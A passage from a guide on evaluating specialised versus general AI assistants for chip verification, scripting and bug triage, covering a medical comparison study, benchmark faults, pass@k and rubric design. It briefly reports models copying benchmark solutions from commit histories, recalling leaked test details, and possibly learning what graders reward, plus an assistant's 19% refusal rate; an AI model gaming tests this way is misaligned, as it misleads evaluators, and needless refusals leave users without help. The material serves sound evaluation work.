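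Blind rating doesn't make a comparison fair if the general models are weak. In *GastroGPT*, published in 2025, experts rated answers on ten simulated stomach and bowel cases without knowing which system had written them. The specialised assistant averaged 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Its lead over Claude was smaller than Claude's lead over GPT-4. The experts may well have judged the answers correctly, but by publication few buyers would have been choosing among those three general models.

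The evaluator should compare the specialised assistant with the best general model that the buyer could use on the day of the test. If the evaluator saves the tasks, documents and instructions, someone can add a newer model to the comparison later. A specialised assistant that only matches the general model may still be worth buying if it is much cheaper. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the smallest version of the specialised MedGemma cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

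### A blinded comparison in medicine

The clearest recent test of specialised assistants against general models comes from medicine. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed two assistants for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Reviewers for *Nature Medicine* objected to much of the method, and the version published there in June 2026 used newer models and included a new test judged by clinicians. The journal also published the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*.

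The published study compared the two assistants with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used 500 exam-style questions from the public MedQA suite, 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench suite of health conversations, and 100 queries that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone had put to its in-house version of GPT during their work. The general models did better on all three sets of tasks.

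For the real queries, the researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. They recruited 12 American clinicians. Three of them, chosen at random, rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing its source. Raters could add notes, and the researchers later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers, excluding refusals, by type of problem.

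| System | Average mark | Queries refused | Problems in raters' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the two specialised assistants. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

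The two assistants seem to have lost marks for different reasons. OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity, and 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers were about it. The researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but the notes only partly support this. According to the notes, OpenEvidence made four factual errors, about the same as GPT-5.2 and Claude with three each, but it omitted safety-critical information 12 times, compared with four times each for the other two.

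UpToDate's low average may come mostly from its refusals. If raters gave each refusal the lowest mark, the queries it answered must have averaged (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68, about as good as the general models. If refusals received higher marks, this figure would be lower. The notes also support this explanation, since they contain about as many complaints about UpToDate's answers as about GPT-5.2's and Claude's. A doctor may prefer an assistant that refuses to one that guesses, or may find it useless, so refusals belong in a separate column as well as in the average.

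### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer called the comparison unfair because the researchers used the specialised assistants through a browser but the general models through an API, an interface for programs. A browser product may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers replied that the assistants offered no API, and that using browsers for the general models would only add more hidden settings. This is a reasonable answer for a buyer, who can't get the assistants in any other form. But because the study compares products, it can't show whether medical specialisation helps.

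On the two public suites, the specialised assistants also answered earlier, from September to November 2025, while the general models answered in February 2026. On the real queries, all the systems answered in the same month, which is one more reason to give that test the most weight.

The reviewers also objected to HealthBench because OpenAI had made the suite, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and an OpenAI model had scored highest. The researchers replaced the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models that were competing. This removes OpenAI's special advantage, but the grading may still favour general models as a group. Both public suites might also have leaked into the models' training data. The real queries avoid these problems, and after a second round of review the researchers described them as the study's primary evidence.

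In that round, the reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers. The researchers refused, because a rambling or badly formatted answer is a defect that would affect doctors in practice. Their choice is right for a buyer, but it leaves unclear how much of the general models' lead came from presentation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that an overall rating favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. The separate marks for correctness are therefore more useful than the average to a buyer who cares mainly about accuracy.

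The source of the queries may also have favoured the general models, because clinicians had chosen to put these queries to a general assistant and might take other questions elsewhere. Adam Rodman, a doctor who uses both kinds of system, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. A sample from OpenEvidence's own records might have contained more of the questions it handles well. Another reviewer pointed out that a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one on NOHARM, a suite of tasks about the safety of medical advice.

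### What carries over to engineering

The clinicians' test would work well in a chip company. The evaluator could take real scripting requests and bug reports, run every system on them in the same month, hide which system wrote each answer and count refusals separately. The requests should come from tickets or email, not from the records of one assistant, so that they include work that engineers give to other tools or do themselves.

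The result itself is less likely to carry over to engineering. The general models in the study could search the web, where much medical knowledge is public. A web search won't find a company's private manuals or the code of its in-house tools, so a specialised assistant with access to them could have a much larger advantage. Testing the general model with the same documents is therefore even more important in engineering. Engineers can also run many of the answers, so they can rely less on ratings to judge correctness than the clinicians did.

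*VeriInteresting* is closer to engineering practice than the medical study. It generally recommends large commercial models where a company is allowed to send its designs to an outside service. Where the company can't do that and prompted local models aren't good enough, it suggests considering domain training. However, its tests cover only single circuits, not scripts for commercial tools or bug triage.

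### When an interested party runs the test

OpenEvidence demanded the retraction of the *Nature Medicine* study. According to Spichak, the company said that the researchers had asked for access to its model to build a competing product, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. A later preprint, in which physicians also judged the answers blind, found that OpenEvidence did better than general models. However, OpenEvidence had paid those physicians and helped to develop and carry out the data collection.

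A stake in the outcome doesn't make a result wrong, but whoever designs a test can choose the rival system, the tasks and the settings. Blinding the judges doesn't prevent those choices from favouring one system.

The strongest recent results in favour of specialised systems also come from a company testing its own product. Noeri published them on 23 November 2026, a week after announcing that it had raised $110 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). It specialised open models for eight uses and tested them on other organisations' task suites against Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. The table gives each system's best score, in per cent.

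| Field | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 66.0 | 55.4 | 40.2 |
| Enterprise operations | 50.4 | 35.8 | 22.0 |
| Law | 40.5 | 18.5 | 7.7 |
| Workflow automation | 67.8 | 56.0 | 48.9 |
| Healthcare | 66.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| Drug discovery | 75.7 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Biology research | 80.0 | 70.3 | 81.4 |
| Medical records | 79.9 | 79.9 | 73.5 |

Noeri says that its systems outperform both rivals. They lead by more than ten points in four fields and by about five in healthcare. In the other three fields, the best general model ties with Noeri's system or scores slightly higher, but Noeri's system was cheaper to run. In workflow automation, the winning system cost $0.49 per task, against $0.35 for Claude, and Noeri's cheaper system led by only 1.5 points.

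Noeri's results are more informative than most company results because it reports effort settings, repeated runs and costs, and says that it tested on tasks that were new to its systems. For finance and law, it also gives the base model's score, which was 48.7% at about $0.02 per task. Noeri's cheapest version scored 57.4% at a similar cost, and its best version scored 66.0% at seven times the cost. Specialisation therefore gained about 9 points at nearly equal cost, and a further 9 points came with extra spending.

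Noeri chose these rivals as the models most teams use. That is reasonable for many buyers, but Anthropic also sells Claude Fable 5.2, which scored higher than Opus 5.5 on Vals AI's compression task. Noeri also changed the data, the harness and the model together, so readers can't tell from its results which change produced the gain. A system whose makers have improved it for one kind of task may have learned what the test suite's graders reward as well as how to do the work. None of the eight suites covers chip design or bug triage.

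A company with a stake in the result can make its comparison more convincing by letting someone else choose the tasks and by publishing every answer. It can also invite the rival system's maker, or an independent engineer who knows that system well, to set it up within the same budget and approve the settings before the first run.

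## Choosing tasks and checking answers in verification, scripting and bug triage

Letting an outsider choose the tasks removes one source of bias, but the outsider can still pick tasks that don't resemble the buyer's work, or tasks with faulty checks. In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in two of the best-known suites of programming tasks, one of which experts had reviewed by hand years earlier. Chip-design suites have had less scrutiny, and some have similar problems.

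### Drawing tasks from real work

The best source of tasks is usually the buyer's records, such as script requests, verification plans and bug reports from the past few months. The evaluator can sort these records by kind and difficulty, draw at random from each group, and weight each group's score by its share of the buyer's real work. A purely random sample would resemble that work but might contain only two or three of the hardest jobs.

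Weighting routine and hard tasks by their share of real requests can change which model scores higher. Suppose a company's engineers made 800 routine requests and 200 hard ones last year, and the evaluator draws 30 of each. The specialised assistant solves 27 routine tasks and 6 hard ones, and the general model solves 24 and 12. The general model solves more tasks in total, 36 to 33. But routine tasks make up 80% of the company's requests, so the specialised assistant's weighted score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, and the general model's is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. A buyer who mainly wants help with hard requests should compare scores on the hard tasks alone.

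It is best to set difficulty levels before running any system, for example based on the time each job took an engineer. Tickets that engineers closed successfully are the easiest to turn into tasks because they come with an answer, but a suite made only of these leaves out the jobs nobody could finish.

The tasks should also be newer than the training data of every system in the comparison. For a specialised assistant, they should be newer than both its last domain training and the documents it can search. A company's private tickets are unlikely to be in a general model's training data, but the training data of an assistant built on the company's records may include both the tickets and their solutions. For instance, Nvidia trained ChipNeMo partly on its own bug reports. Old private tickets therefore tend to favour the specialised assistant, even though they look like the safest choice.

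The material supplied with a recent task can still include the answer. Later comments on a ticket often describe the fix, and a project's commit history (the record of every change to its code) may contain it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro suite after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The evaluator should give each system only the files, comments and commit history that existed when the request arrived.

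### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before a programmer fixed it. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and hidden tests check it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. The others, called regression tests, already pass and should still pass afterwards. They are included to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

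OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from a larger suite. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed those in which they had noticed flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

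In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description did not specify. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that fixed three.

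These percentages apply only to the tasks that were hard for o3. They amount to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the suite. But the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, so faulty tests may explain many of the failures that still separated the leading models.

OpenAI also found that the answers had leaked. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or fixes word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. Overly strict tests make leakage worse, because a model that solves the problem as described may still fail if it has not seen the names used in the original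 fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the withdrawal and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. In a second review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken.

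The engineers flagged weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete fixes, while overly strict tests lower them by rejecting good fixes. These errors may not cancel out when systems are compared, because one system may write more incomplete fixes and another more correct but unusual ones.

### Testing the tasks before the systems

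Before running any system, the evaluator should try each task's check on a few known answers. The check must accept the reference answer and a correct answer that takes a different approach, and it must reject an empty answer and some plausible wrong ones. Trying a correct answer that differs from the reference would have exposed the flaw in the "get_annotation" test.

Simply running the reference answers finds faults. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 202 circuit-writing tasks from two public suites, and only 195 of the reference solutions passed both simulation and synthesis, the step that turns code into a network of logic gates. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) found a circuit in the RTLLM suite whose reference answer failed the suite's test for it.

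Next, an engineer who did not write the task should solve it with only the information that the systems will receive. This shows that the task is possible and its description is complete. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to its verification tasks, keeping one only if an expert's own solution compiled and exercised more than 90% of the design on every measure used. Careful checking takes a lot of expert time. Building the 95 tasks took 19 experts three months.

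Some faults in a comparison appear only when someone reads the failed answers. Bhadra first tested seven models with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Three of them hit the limit and returned no usable code on up to 22 of 60 tasks. With a limit four times as high, one model rose from fifth place to first. Other details of the set-up had also changed between the runs, so the limit may not explain the whole rise. But some unfinished answers had clearly been counted as wrong in the first ranking.

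### How to test a test

In verification, the assistant's answer is a test, usually an assertion or a testbench (a program that feeds inputs to a design and checks the outputs). To judge the test, the evaluator needs a design known to be correct and several versions known to be wrong.

Successful compilation shows only that the tools can read the code. Compilation rates are a poor basis for comparing a specialised assistant with a general model, because domain training often improves them more than it improves correctness. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 156 circuit-writing problems, with ten attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for one specialised model, its base model and the best general model.

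| Model | Compiled | Passed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (base model) | 64.3 | 49.0 |
| ScaleRTL-32B (specialised) | 97.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (general) | 97.3 | 90.8 |

On compilation alone, ScaleRTL and Claude would have tied, but Claude led by almost 16 points when the circuits had to work. The training still helped, raising the compilation rate by 32.7 points and the rate of working circuits by 26.0 points. These tasks involved writing circuits, not testing them, but compilation alone isn't enough to judge assertions either.

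Once a testbench compiles, the evaluator simulates it with the correct design. The testbench should report no errors, because false alarms waste engineers' time. Simulation covers only the inputs that someone chose to try, whereas a formal proof of an assertion covers all permitted inputs. On a large design, however, the formal tool may run out of time before it finds a proof. The proof also depends on the assumptions the engineer gave the tool, and a weak assertion is often easy to prove.

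Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised, such as the share of lines that ran or signals that switched between 0 and 1. Low coverage shows that the tests missed parts of the design, but high coverage doesn't guarantee that they checked its behaviour, since a testbench could run every line without comparing any output with the right value.

Planted bugs give the most direct evidence of whether a test can detect bugs. The evaluator makes a small change to the correct design, such as swapping "less than" for "less than or equal to", and checks whether the assistant's test now fails. The share of planted bugs a test catches is called its mutation score or kill rate. A test that always fails would catch every bug, so only tests that pass on the correct design should count.

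The planted bugs have to be realistic and varied. In one DVBench task, the design is a queue, and the bug makes it drop a value identical to the one before. A testbench can send thousands of random values and miss this, but one that deliberately sends the same value twice in a row will find it. Some changes don't affect a design's behaviour, so no test can catch them. The evaluator should remove these, or a good testbench will appear to have missed a bug.

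### How an assertion can pass without checking anything

Take again the requirement that a circuit grant every request within three clock cycles. In SystemVerilog, the usual language for assertions, the central part of the assertion could be:

`req |-> ##[1:3] gnt`

This assertion requires that if the signal "req" is high, "gnt" must be high one, two or three cycles later. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if "req" never rises, the tool reports that the assertion holds, even if the circuit cannot grant anything. Engineers say such an assertion passes vacuously.

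This can easily happen by accident. The assistant may choose a signal with a similar name that the design never uses, or the testbench may never send a request. In a formal tool, an incorrect assumption may hold the circuit in its reset state, where it ignores all requests. In each case the assertion looks professional, and a reader who doesn't know the design may well approve it.

To detect the problem, the evaluator uses the tool to look for at least one run in which the request signal rises. If there is none, the assertion passed only because its condition was never triggered. The evaluator can then insert a bug that delays the grant to the fifth cycle and confirm that the assertion fails.

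An assertion can also be triggered regularly and still be nearly useless. An assertion that only rules out two simultaneous grants would hold in a circuit that never grants anything. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a formal tool can prove weak and vacuous assertions, and even proof, coverage and planted bugs together do not show that an assertion expresses the intended meaning of the specification. An expert still has to compare at least a sample of the assertions with the specification.

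### Assertions that compile but miss most bugs

*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on 83 open-source designs. In the main test, each model wrote a set of assertions from the specification alone. A formal tool checked them against the correct design, and those it could prove were then tested on 20 versions of the design, each with one planted bug. The table gives percentages for the four best models. The last column shows the result of combining the assertions from three runs.

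| Model | Valid syntax | Proved on correct design | Bugs caught, one run | Bugs caught, three runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 55 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0 | 73 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 65 | 9.8 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.9 | 59 | 9.2 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.2 wrote the cleanest assertions and would have ranked first if the evaluation had checked only syntax and proof. Claude caught slightly more bugs, partly because it wrote more assertions. When the researchers combined three runs, Gemini caught the most bugs. The models differed only slightly, and all of them missed more than 80% of the bugs. They all date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

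One measure of coverage also made Claude's proved assertions look much more thorough than they were in this test. Although 65.7% of the design could affect the signals in those assertions, the proofs relied on only 23.3% of it.

Wu and colleagues then gave Claude the specification together with a design containing five bugs. On some designs, seeing the buggy code helped Claude write assertions that exposed the faults. On larger ones, such as the processor openMSP430, it caught fewer bugs than when it had a correct design. The researchers suggest that the faulty code misled the model into treating errors as intended behaviour. Evaluators should therefore test assistants on faulty designs too, because engineers doing verification rarely have a design known to be correct.

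### Whole testbenches are harder

DVBench, from November 2026, is the most demanding recent suite. An agent receives a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, but can't see the design's code. It has to plan the tests and build a complete testbench, including a program that predicts the correct outputs (the reference model). It can run its work in a simulator and revise it over as many as 300 steps.

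To succeed, the testbench must compile, accept the correct design and catch all ten planted bugs. It must also exceed 90% on four kinds of coverage, and its reference model must make no mistakes. The table shows for how many of the 95 tasks the testbench met each requirement. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses made by OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

| Requirement | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code |
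|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Accepts the correct design | 90 | 89 | 92 |
| Reference model makes no mistakes | 67 | 68 | 56 |
| Catches all ten bugs | 53 | 41 | 44 |
| Meets all coverage targets | 35 | 34 | 28 |
| Meets every requirement | 20 | 16 | 14 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result of the 13 combinations of model and harness, but it succeeded on only 21% of the tasks. Whether the testbenches compiled did not distinguish the systems. Most failures came from missed coverage targets. On 28 of the 53 tasks where Astra caught every bug, its testbench missed at least one coverage target. The experts' testbenches met the targets, so they are achievable, but a buyer who cares mainly about finding bugs may prefer to rank systems on bugs alone. Claude Opus 5.5 would then fall slightly behind DeepSeek.

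Qian and colleagues also examined 50 failures by Astra from an earlier round. They attributed 70% to insufficient testing and 26% to errors in the reference model. In one task, the design had to recognise a 16-bit code that marks a type of network message. The agent's testbench included several wrong codes but none that differed from the right code only in the last bit, so it missed a bug that changed that bit. A list of tests like this can look thorough to a human reader, which is another reason to run the tests against the planted bugs before asking anyone's opinion of them.

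Neither AssertLLM2 nor DVBench reports scores for a specialised assistant, so they show how hard the work is for general models but not whether domain training helps. To find that out, the buyer would have to run the assistant on them.

### Why a suite's name is not enough

Developers often cite Nvidia's CVDP suite, which has 783 problems covering both design and verification. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reported in March that leading models still scored relatively low on it. But a CVDP score may not cover any verification problems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which presents a system that writes circuits, uses only 302 of the problems. It leaves out 187 that ask for testbenches or assertions, because checking them requires a commercial Cadence simulator. It also leaves out 123 comprehension questions, which CVDP grades with a model judge or by how many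 words an answer shares with the reference. Anyone quoting a CVDP score should therefore say which problems it covers.

The quality of a suite's own tests also varies. Bhadra planted bugs in the reference designs of RTLLM, a popular suite of circuit-writing tasks, to see whether its testbenches would catch them. Of the 46 designs that could be checked, 72% had a testbench that caught fewer than 95% of the bugs. Three testbenches caught none, and two of those passed a design even when a main output was the opposite of the correct value, so a model could get such a circuit completely wrong and still receive full marks.

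Some of the planted changes may not have affected behaviour, so the 72% could be too high. Bhadra worked alone and had to correct the results for a suite of 60 tasks built for the same study. At first all 60 testbenches seemed to reach the 95% mark, but after two corrections only 46 did. The testbenches that missed a reversed output are stronger evidence, because a reversed output is a bug under any reasonable definition.

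Bhadra could not repeat the audit on CVDP because Nvidia withholds the reference solutions to keep models from learning them. A buyer with a private suite can keep the solutions from models and still let its own engineers see them and test the checks.

### Running scripts and looking at what changed

The evaluator should run each script in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where mistakes do no lasting harm. Every attempt should start from the same saved state, or a script may succeed because an earlier one already did part of the job.

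The check should examine the script's result, not its commands. If the task is to list the nets that join more than 20 points, the test design should include nets that join 19, 20 and 21 points, so that a script that looks for "at least 20" produces the wrong list. Running the script on a second design that the assistant has not seen helps to catch scripts that contain net names from the first.

If a script changes the design, the evaluator also has to check for side effects. Suppose an engineer asks for a script that replaces the weak buffers (cells that strengthen a signal) in one block of a chip. The evaluator confirms that no weak buffers remain in that block and that the circuit still computes the same thing. The evaluator then compares the rest of the design and the files on disk with copies from before the run to see whether the script also changed other blocks, deleted a report or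 left a setting altered.

It is less clear how far a check should go beyond the request. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gave models hardware and low-level software tasks that didn't mention security, then tested whether the code was secure. On the first attempt, Gemini 3 Pro met 93.9% of the functional requirements but only 42.5% of the security ones. In one example of a security flaw, a register should lock after the first write, but an attacker can still change it through a second route into the chip.

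Under OpenAI's standard, a test for something the description never requested is a fault in the task. Chen and colleagues deliberately include such tests, because an engineer would want the protection without having to ask. For scripts, it seems fair to fail an answer for unrequested damage, such as deleting files, since any competent engineer would avoid it. Requirements that depend on a company's own practices should appear in the task; otherwise the specialised assistant will have an advantage because it knows them.

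### Counting repeated attempts

Language models can give a different answer each time, so the evaluator should run each task several times. The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts come from the n − c failures. When there are fewer than k failures, pass@k is 100%.

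If a system succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, a company could advertise its score as either 20% (pass@1) or 78% (pass@5). Pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 78%.

The evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Two systems can both have a pass@1 of 20% across ten tasks but differ widely in pass@5. If the first always solves two of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 is also 20%. If the second solves every task in 2 of 10 attempts, its pass@5 is 78%. The second is more useful to an engineer who can test five scripts and keep the one that works. The first may be better for unattended work if the company knows which tasks it can handle.

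The choice of k in pass@k can reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues report that, on a suite of circuit-writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.0% to 71.8% on pass@1 but trailed it 85.3% to 90.4% on pass@20.

Repeated attempts may particularly help specialised models. In the Nvidia study that included ScaleRTL, the specialised models were the most inconsistent group, often failing on problems they had solved in another attempt. The study's figures imply that ScaleRTL solved between 87% and 90% of problems at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), and Claude Opus 4.6 between 93% and 96%. Claude's lead would therefore shrink from almost 16 points with one attempt to between three and nine points with ten. Nvidia used pass@5 for ChipNeMo's easier scripts, which is reasonable if engineers can check five scripts quickly. An evaluator should also report pass@1, because many engineers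 will run the first script they get.

### Would an engineer accept the code?

A project's maintainers may still reject code that passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, measures this gap for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the suite's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks. They decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and gave a reason when they would not.

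Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68 = 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. An evaluator who had not included human patches would have mistaken some of the reviewers' strictness for faults in the models' work.

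Some rejected patches were untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the tests had missed real errors. GPT-5's patches had much lower code quality than those of Anthropic's models, a difference that tests alone would not have shown.

The study has several limits. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

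In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI, by contrast, found that many tests reject correct answers, but it examined only tasks that a strong model had struggled with. METR's sample was small and drew on models of varying strength, which probably made more real mistakes.

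The buyer could have engineers review a sample of the scripts that pass, mixed with some that colleagues wrote. Style matters little in a script used once, but a script that a team will maintain for years has to be readable. A specialised assistant could have an advantage here if it has learned the company's conventions.

### Measuring bug triage against the record

For bug triage, the evaluator usually compares the assistant's decisions with what the company later recorded. The evaluator needs to split the reports by date, so that the assistant learns only from reports filed before, say, 1 July, and the test uses only later ones. If the evaluator splits the reports at random, one report of a bug may end up in the training data and another report of the same bug in the test, and the assistant can copy the answer from the first.

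Each report should also appear as it did on the day it arrived. Tracking systems often overwrite fields, so an old ticket may show its final severity, a link to the fix or a comment such as "passing this to the memory team". The general model needs a list of the engineers and what each works on, since it has no other source for their names.

The usual measure for assigning bugs is top-k accuracy, the share of reports for which the recorded engineer is among the assistant's first k suggestions. Top-1 matters if the software assigns bugs automatically, and top-3 or top-5 if a person chooses from a list. Any result should be compared with a simple baseline that always names the engineer who received the most bugs before the split date. If that engineer also receives 30% of the later reports, an assistant with 34% top-1 accuracy is only four percentage points better than the baseline.

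The engineer recorded for a bug may only have passed the report on, or may have taken the bug because the right person was on holiday. Sometimes several people could have fixed it equally well. A specialised assistant trained on the company's records can learn these assignment patterns, and a test based on the same records will score it higher for repeating them.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test has 200 bug reports, and the records name the team leader for 60 of them. The leader fixed 20 of these bugs and passed on the other 40. The table compares the first suggestion with the recorded name and with the person who fixed the bug.

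| Method | Matches the recorded name | Matches the person who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the team leader | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| General model | 68 (34%) | 80 (40%) |
| Specialised assistant | 92 (46%) | 68 (34%) |

The specialised assistant scores higher against the recorded names because it often suggests the team leader, who is also the person the records often name. The general model is better at finding the person who can fix the bug. It is therefore usually better to check answers against the name of the person who fixed it, although experienced engineers should still review a sample and list everyone who would have been a reasonable choice. If people are often interchangeable, it may be fairer to check only whether the assistant chose the right team.

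Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of duplicate detection because most reports are new. If 100 of 1,000 reports are duplicates, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Suppose an assistant flags 120 reports and is right about 80. It has found 80% of the duplicates (its recall), and 67% of its flags are correct (its precision). Its accuracy is 94%, only four points better than flagging nothing. When the assistant flags a duplicate, it should identify the earlier report so an engineer can check the match.

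Severity has a similar problem, because in many reports nobody changed the default level. The evaluator should report results for each level separately and count how many critical bugs the assistant labelled as minor, because that mistake can do far more harm than the reverse.

For fault location, the assistant ranks the files most likely to contain the bug, and the evaluator compares them with the files that the fix changed. Top-k accuracy works here too, but the evaluator has to say whether finding one of the changed files is enough. A fix may also change documentation or unrelated code, and an engineer should remove those files from the reference answer. Reports that do not describe bugs have no faulty file, so the test should also record how often each system recognises them.

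## Writing rubrics for correctness, depth and practicality

A program can compare the engineer an assistant suggests with the one in the company's records, but it can't check whether a triage note explains a bug well enough for someone to act on it. People or model judges have to grade that, and they need a rubric, a written list of criteria with scales or points. Most buyers want answers that are correct, deep and practical, but graders differ on what "deep" and "practical" mean.

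### Turning praise into items

"Shows deep understanding" is a poor criterion because two graders can agree about everything a triage note contains and still give it different marks. A good item describes something a grader can check for. Depth can become three items: the note names the cause, traces how the cause produces the symptom, and rules out at least one other plausible cause. For practicality, the items can be that the note gives a command that runs on the tool version stated in the task, states a risk, and gives a next step.

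The same approach works for other kinds of task:

| Task | Vague criterion | Item that a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Thorough | Says which requirement in the specification each assertion covers |
| Scripting | Practical | Warns that the script overwrites the existing timing report |
| Bug triage | Insightful | Explains why the failure appears only after a restart |

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) contains instructions for a model that writes rubrics for code changes, and they suit human writers too. Each item should cover one aspect, begin with a verb such as "identifies", refer to details of the case and carry a weight. Most items containing "and" should be split in two, because a grader who finds only half of what such an item requires can't mark it correctly. Items also shouldn't overlap. If two of them reward naming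 the cause, the cause unintentionally counts double.

Each rubric item should state the fact that the grader has to check. For example, "names the missing reset" is better than "names the correct cause", which a grader can apply only if they already know the cause. *PRBench* (2025), which presents a large set of expert-written criteria for law and finance, adds that objective, self-contained items help keep a grader's taste in style out of the marks.

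Some rubric items should describe what an answer must not contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested Google's AI summaries on medical questions, and about 30% of its 41,180 criteria were of this kind. Without such items, a triage note that lists five possible causes earns the mark for including the right one, even though the engineer still has to investigate all five. An item can also be too easy to satisfy. "States a risk" would reward advice to make a backup first, which fits almost any task, so the rubric should name the risks that matter for the task being graded.

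### Overall scores, described levels and yes-or-no items

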